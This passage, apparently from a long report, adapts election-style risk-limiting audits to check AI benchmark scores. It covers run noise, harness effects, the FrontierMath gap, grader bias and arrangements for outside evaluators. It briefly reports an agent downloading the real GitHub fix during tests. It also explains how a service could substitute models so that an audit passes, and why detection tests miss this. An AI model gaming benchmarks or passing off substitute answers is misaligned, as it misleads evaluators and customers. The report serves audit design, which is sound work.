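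Real benchmarks fall somewhere between these cases. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. In the data from Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, half the upper limit of 2.2 for that score. A weaker model that averaged 22.3% had a standard deviation of 1.8, close to its limit of 1.9. Estimates from ten runs are rough, but the formula's upper limit seems too high for some models and about right for others.

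*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. In the example with 100 uncertain items, re-running the same items involves only prediction noise, with a standard error of 1.0 point. Running 500 new questions of the same kind would add data noise and raise the standard error back to 1.8 points.

### What flipped answers cost the audit

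An item flips if its outcome differs between two runs. In the same example, about half of the 100 uncertain items will flip, 25 from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right. That is 5% of the benchmark in each direction.

These flips cancel out on average, so the claim that the score exceeds 75% is still true. But the auditor can no longer bet the maximum, since overstatements are now likely. Each draw multiplies the evidence by 1 + λ(0.05 − D), where D is the recorded outcome minus the re-run outcome, and the best fixed bet is now λ = 0.43. A match then multiplies the evidence by 1.02, an overstatement by 0.59 and an understatement by 1.45. The logarithm of the evidence grows on average by

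0.90 ln 1.0215 + 0.05 ln 0.5915 + 0.05 ln 1.4515 = 0.0115

at each draw. Reaching 20 takes about 3.00/0.0115, or 260 draws, instead of 59. Without replacement, it takes about 175 items instead of 56.

| Items that flip, half in each direction | Draws in a comparison audit |
|---|---|
| None | 59 |
| 2% | 98 |
| 5% | 155 |
| 10% | 260 |
| 13% | 330 |
| 20% | 490 |

A polling audit of the same claim ignores the record and needs about 430 draws. Comparing single runs takes more draws than that if more than about 17% of items flip.

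Measured flip rates are high enough to matter. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) re-ran coding agents on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and a median of 13% of the tasks flipped. Easier tasks probably flip less often, but Devstral-2's standard deviation of 1.1 points implies that about 12% of all 500 tasks would flip between two of its runs.

A developer can shorten the audit by recording each item's average over many trials. An item that the model solves half the time is then recorded as 0.5, so a wrong answer in the re-run counts as an overstatement of 0.5 instead of 1. In the example, this cuts the audit from 260 draws to about 130, and the auditor doesn't have to run any extra trials. Developers that already average 10 or 25 trials have the data they need.

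### Why the best of several runs overstates the score

Suppose a developer runs a benchmark ten times and publishes only the highest score, along with that run's item-level record. Every row in the record is genuine, but the highest score is partly due to luck, so a re-run will probably score lower. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten is on average 2.3 points above the model's expected score. One configuration tested by Bjarnason and colleagues averaged 23.9% over ten runs, and its best run scored 26.4%.

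In the comparison audit, this appears as more overstatements than understatements. If the reported 80% is 2.5 points too high, a typical re-run would give 77.5%, only 2.5 points above the 75% threshold. With 10% of items flipping, the audit would still usually confirm the claim, but it would need about 1,000 draws instead of 260, or roughly two thirds of the benchmark if it draws without replacement. With a 2-point tolerance, the claim would usually be false, because 77.5% is below 78%.

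Choosing the best trial for each item inflates the score far more. In another harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of items on an average attempt and 52.9% in at least one of five. A developer that reported 52.9% as a single-attempt score would overstate the score by 18.5 points.

### What a different harness changes

Small changes in method usually have small effects on a score, but occasionally they have large ones. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper on a new type of language model, checked its own harness against 18 published scores for earlier models. The median difference was about two points, but two coding scores differed by about 13 points because the original scripts generated or processed the answers differently.

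The harness affects scores more on agent benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified changes GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found gaps between harnesses running the same model of 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models and 39.2 points for a tenth.

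Liu and Han argue that comparisons between harnesses mostly rely on single runs, so part of each gap may be noise. They ran seven models through three harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness flipped 13% of outcomes, the same share as repeating a run. On a set of 445 tasks, eight of the 12 differences between harnesses were within 5 points.

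But they also found large effects for particular models. The OpenCode harness trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it didn't continue responses that hit the output limit. With another model, it scored 14 points higher than one of the other harnesses. An auditor who uses a different harness therefore can't apply a standard correction for the difference.

Less visible settings, such as web access and machine resources, can also change scores. When Liu and Han first ran their tests with web access, the model downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen trials, so they discarded those runs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the most and least generous machine resources. The Terminal-Bench team has since recalibrated the time, processor and memory limits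 in version 4.0 so that they don't affect scores.

A model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosts and found that some hosts cut answers short or returned errors under heavy use. One host ignored the setting for reasoning effort. In Batzner and colleagues' collection of results, 98% of entries don't identify the platform that served the model.

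Scores on multiple-choice tests are easier to reproduce. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA-Diamond results with scores that eight developers had reported or endorsed. Those scores ranged from 2.7 points below Epoch AI's to 2.8 points above, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is some evidence that large overstatements are rare on this test. But Epoch AI's standard errors were 2.0 to 3.2 points, so for six of the eight models even a 5-point overstatement would not have been significant.

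### The FrontierMath scores

Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In 2025, independent tests on FrontierMath gave two OpenAI models much lower scores than OpenAI had reported.

In December 2024, OpenAI said that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, while rival models scored around 2%. Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025 and got about 10%, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3*. The gap was similar for the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI reported 32% when the model could use Python, and Epoch AI measured 11%.

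One explanation is how much computing the model used on each problem. At the launch, OpenAI's Mark Chen said the o3 result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to a report carried by BusinessGhana. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, had the model's written reasoning from the high-scoring o3-mini run. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, he described it as extremely long, with the model catching many of its own errors. He was fairly sure nobody could get that performance from the public version.

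The model and the problems had also changed. Crouse notes that OpenAI's December score came from a prerelease version of o3, and that the number of problems was different by April. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* that OpenAI described the released model as "tuned for speed". For o3-mini, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different set of problems. These accounts don't measure how much each change contributed.

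According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI also owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to their solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50. The explanations above don't depend on that access.

An audit of the claim that the released o3 scored above 20% would probably have ended in a full re-run and a corrected score of about 10%. If the claim had instead named the prerelease model and its computing budget, an auditor would have needed OpenAI's help to test it. Both scores could be correct for their set-ups, but readers couldn't tell from the headline figure of 25% which set-up it described.

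The choice of items alone can change the score substantially. In Liu and Han's tests with Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 80% to 82% of the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks and about 95% of the others. An auditor who re-ran only the hard tasks would see a large shortfall even with the same model and harness.

### A re-run that matched

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and anyone can download its weights. Three weeks later, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published results from its own tests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that CAISI ran the model on its own servers, so the tests didn't depend on answers from Z.ai.

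CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings for temperature, context length, output length and reasoning. It ran a version of the model compressed to 8-bit numbers, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version. It reproduced Z.ai's reported scores on GPQA-Diamond and the 2026 AIME to check that neither the compression nor a configuration error had lowered performance.

The mathematics results depended on the prompt. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, scores on CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower. GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% with the prompt, so the drop was about 5 to 10 points. That drop alone could use up the whole tolerance in the worked example.

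In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, with a standard error of 2.0 points. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the system prompt, harness and token budget. CAISI used 489 of the 500 tasks, a general-purpose harness and a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens. It gave every model the same budget, which helps in comparing them, but an auditor checking a developer's score would have to use the developer's budget.

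CAISI treated the two matching scores as evidence that its own set-up worked. This is a sensible check, and Epoch AI describes evaluators similarly experimenting with a host until they can replicate known scores. But an audit would be circular if the auditor adjusted the settings until they reproduced the score under audit. The auditor can avoid this by checking the set-up on a different benchmark, then committing to the settings before drawing any items.

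### When the grader is wrong

Even if the model's answer stays the same, the grade can be wrong. A simple grading program may reject a correct answer because of its format. Epoch AI found three older models that scored only 13% to 15% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing would give 25%, because they often failed to write their answers in the required form.

AI graders can make errors in both directions. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, describe a grader by two rates. Its sensitivity s is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate α is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the true score is θ, the grader will report

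q = sθ + α(1 − θ).

Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model with a true score of 80% gets 82%. A model with a true score of 70% gets 75.5%, so an audit with this grader could confirm that the model scores above 75%. A full re-run with the same grader would give the same result. The risk limit covers random sampling error, not bias in the grades.

A re-run's score can hide a serious change in the model's answers. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) repeated an evaluation on 421 coding problems. For one model, the share of answers that weren't valid Python rose from 0.4% to 67%, but the AI grader's score fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%. The score counted a problem as solved if the grader accepted any of 32 attempts, and the grader accepted 61% of the invalid answers. Fetanat couldn't trace the cause because the records of the model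 files and serving settings were incomplete.

If people check some of the answers, the auditor can estimate the grader's two rates and solve for the true score:

θ = (q − α)/(s − α).

This correction works poorly when the grader accepts wrong answers almost as often as correct ones, because it then divides by a small number, which magnifies every error. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a model with an AI grader on MMLU-Pro. Even in the ideal case, only six pairings would need fewer human grades with this correction than with people grading a random sample directly.

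A simpler correction uses the average difference between the AI's grades and the human ones. Suppose the AI grader passes 82% of the re-run answers. People then check 100 re-run answers, chosen at random, and find that the AI accepted six wrong answers and rejected four correct ones. The AI was too generous by 2 points, so the corrected score is 80%. With only 100 checks, the correction has a standard error of about 3 points, which is large compared with a 5-point tolerance.

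In a risk-limiting audit, the auditor can have people grade every sampled re-run and use those grades in the betting test. If the developer's original grader was too generous, its errors will then show up as overstatements. The auditor can also treat the AI grader's grades as predictions and the human grades as outcomes, using the same correction formula as for predictions from earlier models. Either way, the risk limit covers the AI grader's mistakes but not the human graders' mistakes.

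## Escalating to a full re-run, and who can require it

A risk-limiting audit ends with either a confirmed claim or a full re-run. If the sample hasn't confirmed the score, someone has to pay for more trials, supply the model and accept a published correction. Election law can compel officials to finish an audit, but AI developers mostly decide for themselves how far an outside check goes.

### From an inconclusive sample to a new score

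In the worked example, with a reported 80% and a threshold of 75%, suppose that 10% of the items flip between runs and that bad luck has pushed the evidence down to 0.1 after 150 draws. Even if the record is honest, it would typically take about 460 more draws for the evidence to reach 20. The auditor may keep drawing, but running every remaining item is simpler.

The auditor can jump to a full re-run at any time. Blom and colleagues call this "cut to the chase", and note that anything that makes a full count more likely cannot increase the risk. Suppose the claim is false. The auditor can wrongly confirm it only if the evidence reaches 20 before the jump. Jumping removes any later chance of the evidence reaching 20 and adds no new chance of error, because the full re-run will show that the claim is false. The risk therefore stays within 5% even if the auditor jumps on a hunch or because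 the developer asks.

If an auditor gives up early, for example because the money runs out at item 150, and nobody runs the remaining items, a false score stays in circulation.

During the full re-run, the auditor should keep the outcomes of the items already sampled and run only the others. Running the sampled items again would produce a different list of outcomes from the one that was sampled, and the risk limit would not apply to it. Keeping the earlier outcomes also means that an audit that samples without replacement never takes more trials than a full re-run from the start.

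The auditor then publishes the new score, whichever way it comes out. Until then, an unconfirmed claim has not been shown to be false, and it would be a mistake to announce that the score had "failed its audit". Blom and colleagues point out that an audit can fail to confirm a correct result because the original records contain many errors or because the margin is small. If a full re-run would find 377 correct answers, the claim is true by two answers, and the auditor would have to run nearly all the items to establish that.

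### How often an honest score would escalate

Suppose a developer runs the benchmark once and publishes whatever score it gets. With 100 uncertain items, as in the earlier example, each run has a standard error of 1.0 point, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.0, or about 1.4 points. The table shows roughly how this developer would fare in a comparison audit.

| Tolerance | Full re-run would find the claim false | Audit needs more than 90% of the items | Claim false if both sides average five trials per item |
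|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 26% | About 50% | 6% |
| 2 points | 9% | About 25% | 0.1% |
| 3 points | 2% | 9% | Almost never |
| 5 points | 0.03% | 0.3% | Almost never |

The third column is higher than the second because it also includes claims that are true by only about a point.

An honest developer would run little risk of having to accept a correction by chance if the tolerance were 5 points, but at 2 points the risk would be about 9% per score. A developer that had ten such scores audited at a model launch would have a 61% chance of at least one correction. The risk would be higher for noisier models, reaching 23% per score when the standard error of a single run is at its upper limit of 1.8 points.

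Repeated trials are the best way to reduce corrections caused by chance. Averaging five trials per item, in both the developer's record and the re-run, makes such corrections very rare at a 2-point tolerance. A developer that has published a single run can't get this protection afterwards, so it has a reason to run more trials before publishing.

### A second measurement

A full hand count defines the correct outcome of an election, but a full re-run of a benchmark is only a second measurement. Like the developer's original run, it contains noise and depends on a harness. If the auditor finds 373 correct answers out of 500, or 74.6%, the claim of a score above 75% is false, but three more correct answers would have made it true.

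The parties can handle this with rules agreed before the draw. One rule is to fix the harness for the whole audit. Changing the harness can move a score by ten points or more, so without this rule a developer that dislikes the result could ask for a different harness, and an auditor could choose one that the model handles badly. If the developer's harness is unusual, the auditor can also run a standard one and publish both scores, but only the score from the agreed harness determines whether the claim holds.

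The number of trials needs the same treatment. Suppose a model's expected score is 74%, so the claim is usually false. The model still has a 14% chance of scoring above 75% on a single full re-run with a standard error of 1.0 point. If the developer can ask for up to five full re-runs and needs only one to succeed, the chance rises to 52%. If the auditor averages all five, it falls to about 1%. Extra runs therefore help only if every run counts and nobody can add more after seeing the average.

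The sample has to measure the same quantity as the full re-run. For example, if the claim is about a five-trial average, the auditor runs each sampled item five times.

The auditor should publish the corrected score and its standard error next to the original score. If the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.4 points, a drop from 80% to 74.6% is almost four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. A drop from 80% to 78.8% would falsify a claim with a 1-point tolerance, but chance could easily explain it. The auditor should say when chance could explain a drop, since readers may otherwise take any correction as evidence of cheating.

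Readers also need to know how the auditor got the result. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a standard form covering who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. They scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on each part of the form, from 0 to 2. Descriptions of the procedure averaged 1.15, but access and resources averaged only 0.35. Information on how auditors were chosen and paid averaged 0.15, and 17 of the 20 reports included none. A sceptical reader would look for those details first when an auditor's score replaces the developer's own.

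### What a full re-run costs

Sampling saves the most when each item takes several trials. The auditor avoids repeating trials on the unsampled items, and can sample fewer items because averaging the trials removes much of the noise. The table assumes $4 a trial, a 5-point tolerance and the same 100 uncertain items. The audit figures are rough and assume the record is accurate.

| Trials per item | Full re-run | Comparison audit |
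|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 trials, $2,000 | 175 trials, $700 |
| 5 | 2,500 trials, $10,000 | 350 trials, $1,400 |
| 25 | 12,500 trials, $50,000 | 1,500 trials, $6,000 |

With one trial per item and a tolerance as tight as 2 points, a typical audit would need about 375 of the 500 items, and the money saved would barely cover the cost of designing the sample.

The price of a run varies with the model, the reasoning effort and the length of the tasks. At the prices in *Evaluating More with Less*, a single full run of SWE-bench Verified with the agent tested there would probably cost a few hundred dollars. A leading developer could easily afford that, but an academic auditor checking many models at 25 trials per item might not be able to afford the audit.

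People and time may be harder to find than money. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models with audits of a company's systems and governance. It rates model audits highest for both cost and disruption to releases, because they need scarce specialists, dedicated infrastructure and repeated testing. The results of model audits also go out of date fastest. Major models come out roughly every 110 days, according to an Epoch AI estimate the paper cites, so a slow audit could confirm a score for a model that most customers have stopped using.

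Escalating to a full re-run can save time. An auditor with enough computing capacity can run all 500 items at once, which takes only as long as the slowest item. An auditor who samples in rounds has to wait for the slowest item in each round. A developer in a hurry might reasonably pay for the full re-run on the first day.

### Why somebody has to be obliged to finish

The 5% risk limit assumes that every unconfirmed claim goes to a full re-run and that the auditor publishes the result. Suppose this happens only a fraction q of the time. The chance that a false score stands uncorrected can then be as high as

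1 − 0.95q.

If q is 1, this is 5%. If q is 0.5, meaning the auditor finishes and publishes half the time, it is 52.5%. If the developer can always stop an audit that is going badly, q is 0 and a false score may never be corrected. The sampling statistics are the same in all three cases.

Letting developers stop an audit also distorts what the public sees. If 20 developers each submit a false score, a 5% risk limit allows an average of one wrong confirmation. If the other 19 can cancel their audits quietly, that wrong confirmation may be the only result published.

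Large developers currently choose their own reviewers. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports experts' concern that, without agreed standards and legislation, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems. A company can also decline to be reviewed. Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

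### What outside evaluators can do inside the companies

Access has nevertheless grown quickly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started to receive "employee-like access". A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives some of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

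These are strong publication rights, and METR has already shown how to correct a document publicly. While Anthropic was revising its February 2026 report on risks, METR (2026) published both its original review of one section and an updated review, with an appendix explaining the differences. It also promised a further review if the final version of the report changed anything that affected its opinions. An auditor who replaces a benchmark score could similarly publish both the original and the new score and explain the difference.

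In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had read a private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's statement is much like a benchmark claim that sits right at its threshold. METR could only publish its disagreement, whereas in a risk-limiting audit the new measurement would also have replaced the old one.

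Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, goes further and argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. He also considers METR too small and too close to Anthropic, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. He wrote this a month before Anthropic announced its terms. The veto-free publication rights address part of his criticism, but they don't make the access permanent.

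OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff review OpenAI's internal tests of model behavior. Transluce can use some of its own tests and ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

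In a benchmark audit, the "more access" that a developer refuses could be a full re-run. Transluce's right to disclose the refusal would at least prevent the developer from cancelling quietly. Readers could then treat the score as unconfirmed, though they wouldn't have a corrected figure.

The other assessors work under somewhat different terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR may set its own priorities, but only within one training run and an agreed level of resources. Apollo Research may publish unfavorable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. If a finding is based on a conversation with an employee, Apollo Research needs either a formal statement from OpenAI or independent evidence.

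Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed the project, which might prevent Apollo Research from reaching a definite finding. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported complaints from other researchers that the whole program fell far short of what the company had promised.

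None of these projects is designed to audit a published benchmark score. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes closest in method. It proposes that developers state their safety claims and that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify them. A risk-limiting audit tests a reported score in the same way, but adds a fixed error rate and a duty to continue testing if the score is not confirmed.

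### Proposals and rules

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out a broader system of private auditors with access to confidential information. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the company. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, which they recommend as a starting point for advanced AI in general. AAL-2 uses more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements, and they propose it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

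An audit of answers from the developer's own servers would require a good deal of trust in the developer, however small its risk limit. Readers would learn more from a report that gave both the risk limit and the assurance level than from one that gave only one of them.

The proposal would also let auditors define the measures and adjust the scope when problems appear. That is sensible for a general safety audit, but a risk-limiting audit tests a fixed claim, so the auditor would have to choose the measures before drawing the sample. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Standard terms would stop them from seeking out a lenient auditor.

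Some evaluation specialists want third parties to run all the benchmarks that developers report at a model's release. The developer would name the benchmarks and submit the model at least a week before launch, and the third party would commit to publishing the results on launch day. Most audits of developers' scores would then be unnecessary, because developers would no longer produce the scores themselves. This would also be the most expensive option, since every score would require a full run. Auditing a sample of the developer's own results would cost less and provide some of the same discipline.

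Many leading developers have signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Gomez and colleagues explain that its eighth commitment requires each signatory to make someone responsible for assessing how it manages systemic risks, and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company decides whether to use its own staff or outsiders for the assessment. A board that learned of a wrong benchmark score this way could order a correction, but this commitment doesn't give a buyer or an outside auditor the right to demand one.

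| Arrangement | Who chooses the tests | Who can demand more runs | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, in assessing risks, incidents and practices | METR has internal tools, but no reported power to compel a benchmark re-run | METR, with narrow redactions by Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, within an agreed scope | OpenAI decides on requests for more access | Transluce, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
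| *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal | The auditor | The auditor can adjust the scope | Public summaries or redacted reports, with full reports for boards and sometimes regulators |
| Third-party testing of all release benchmarks | The developer names the benchmarks | Not settled | The outside organization, at launch |
| EU Code of Practice, eighth commitment | Whoever the developer makes responsible | The developer's board | Results go to the board |

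### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons for some of these limits. Anthropic argues that parts of its safety work could help malicious actors, and that information about computing and training is commercially sensitive. Reuters reports that the companies also worry about embedded evaluators taking secrets to rivals. In talks with evaluators, the companies have discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators work and barring them from working at another company at the same time. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information a company wants to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

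For a benchmark audit, the overlap is much smaller. The auditor needs the model's answers, the settings and the item-level record, and the public needs little more than the score, its error and the test conditions. None of this requires access to training methods. If a developer wants to keep a harness or prompt secret, the auditor could inspect it on site under a confidentiality agreement, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for sensitive information. Redactions can still hide important information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a useful statement that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing further that was important to its conclusions.

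A ban on publishing results about internal-only models would be a bigger obstacle. OpenAI's first FrontierMath score for o3 came from a prerelease version. Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI could have advertised that score while an auditor could not have published a correction. A developer that publishes a model's score should have to let the auditor publish one too.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. But a wrong benchmark score needs only a correction, and customers may rely on the wrong score until that correction is published. A few days for the developer to check for factual errors should be enough.

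A score doesn't have to be final on launch day. The developer could label it "unaudited" and name the date by which the auditor will confirm or replace it, much as officials announce election results on the night and certify them later. This would address the objection about launch timing, which is harder to dismiss because an audit that has to finish before release gives the auditor power over the release date, and a late escalation could delay a product over what turns out to be noise.

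If no law requires the audit to be finished, a contract could. Before the dice roll, the developer would agree to supply the model for up to a full re-run. It would deposit the full cost with a third party and get back whatever the auditor didn't spend, so the auditor couldn't run out of money when the evidence turned unfavorable. The auditor would be free to publish the outcome on the agreed date, or to report that the developer had withdrawn. A developer could still refuse to sign, or sign and break the contract. Large customers could discourage this by accepting only scores that come with such a contract.

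## When the developer supplies the answers being audited

The 5% risk limit holds only if each outcome the auditor sees is the true outcome of a randomly drawn item. Public dice rolls and a published program ensure that the draw is random. Ensuring that the outcomes are true is harder, because if a model runs only on its developer's servers, the auditor can query it only through those servers.

### Audits of an untrustworthy record

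Election auditors rely on paper for this premise. Stark calls a paper record trustworthy if a full hand count of it would show the true winners. For that, voters have to mark the paper themselves or check it, and officials have to keep it secure until the audit ends. A separate compliance audit looks for evidence that the paper is complete and intact. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (2012) calls a risk-limiting audit without strong evidence of this kind "mere theater". *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) points out that a risk-limiting audit generally can't detect an untrustworthy paper record.

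Ballot-marking devices show how the premise can fail even when there are paper ballots. A voter chooses candidates on a touchscreen and the machine prints the ballot. If faulty or hacked software prints a different name, a perfect hand count will reproduce the error. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, conclude that no audit can confirm an election run on current devices. In experiments that Stark cites, voters rarely checked the printout or noticed errors in it. A voter who does notice can ask for a fresh ballot but can't prove that the machine was at fault. Testing the machines can't rule out an altered outcome either, according to *Testing Cannot Tell Whether Ballot-Marking Devices Alter Election Outcomes* (2019).

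Stark (2024) argues in *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity* that Georgia's hand count of its 2020 presidential ballots, which the state called a risk-limiting audit, couldn't establish who had won, whatever its result. He also disputes state officials' claim that the count proved the machines had flipped no votes. Georgia required in-person voters to use ballot-marking devices, and the audit had no way to check whether the devices had printed what voters chose. The state also lacked a reliable inventory of ballots. In Fulton County, the reported totals omitted at least 11 of 1,927 tally sheets, which held more than 3,900 votes in a state decided by fewer than 12,000. Stark finds no indication of widespread fraud, and the 11 sheets would have added 706 votes to Joe Biden's lead.

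Answers from a developer's servers are like the printout from such a device, because the auditor receives text from the developer's software and can't see which model wrote it. Appel and colleagues name two properties that a voting system needs before an audit can confirm its results. A system is contestable if a wrong outcome caused by software can always produce public evidence of a problem, and defensible if officials can publicly prove that a correct outcome is correct. A re-run through the developer's service has neither property. The lack of defensibility hurts honest developers most. If a rival alleges that a stronger model answered the auditor's questions, the developer can't disprove the allegation with the answers alone.

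### The step of the proof that fails

Let pᵢ be the chance that the i-th answer the auditor sees is correct. The auditor bets λᵢ on it at odds based on Cᵢ, the chance of a correct answer if the model scored exactly 75%. On average, the bet multiplies the evidence by

1 + λᵢ(pᵢ − Cᵢ).

By the first step of the proof, this is at most 1 when the claim is false. That step requires pᵢ to be no greater than Cᵢ, which follows from a low true score only if the answers come from the model under audit.

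Suppose the named model would score 70%, but 80% of the answers that reach the auditor are correct. With the fixed bet of 0.267 from the polling audit, each draw multiplies the evidence by 1.013 on average, instead of the 0.987 expected from the named model's own answers. The evidence reaches 20 after about 430 draws, just as it would for a model that scored 80%, and the chance of a wrong confirmation is close to 100%. Escalating to a full re-run doesn't help, because the same service would supply the answers.

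If the service runs the same substitute model for everybody, the answers still form a fixed list and the risk limit holds for that list, but the result is about the wrong model. If the service treats auditors differently from customers, the confirmed score describes a product that customers don't get. If the answers depend on which items the auditor has drawn, there is no fixed list, so the auditor can't use the sample to draw conclusions about the remaining items.

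A developer or host can break the premise without meaning to deceive anyone. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, note that a busy service might balance its load by sending requests to a different version of a model. But companies have also responded selectively to scrutiny. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters report on scam advertisements on Meta's platforms. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used and removed the advertisements those searches found, which spared it the cost of checking advertisers systematically.

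### Tests for a substituted model

Most research on this problem concerns companies that host open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A host can save money by answering some requests with a smaller or compressed model. Cai and colleagues tried several ways of catching this. In earlier work, text classifiers that learn each model's style had told different models apart about 98% of the time. They were right only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, when distinguishing a model from its own 8-bit version. Asking a model to identify itself usually revealed only its family and developer.

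Model equality testing compares a batch of answers from the service with a batch from a trusted copy of the model. If the same model wrote both, answers from different batches should agree, token by token, as often as answers within one batch. Cai and colleagues found that for smaller models the test detected an 8-bit version less than 20% of the time, even when that version answered every request. The test detected 8-bit versions of larger models more often, but when they answered only a fifth of the requests, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate.

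Failing to detect that answers came from a compressed model may not matter much in a score audit. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. Smaller models can lose more accuracy, though. Llama-3-8B scored 20.4% on a mathematics benchmark, and its 8-bit version scored 15.2%.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service.

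1. Send a prompt to the service once and to a trusted local copy of the model 100 times.
2. Score every answer by how far down the local copy's list of likely next tokens its words tend to fall.
3. Find the position of the service's answer among the 100 local ones.
4. Repeat this for 100 prompts and check whether the positions are spread evenly, as they should be if both models are the same.

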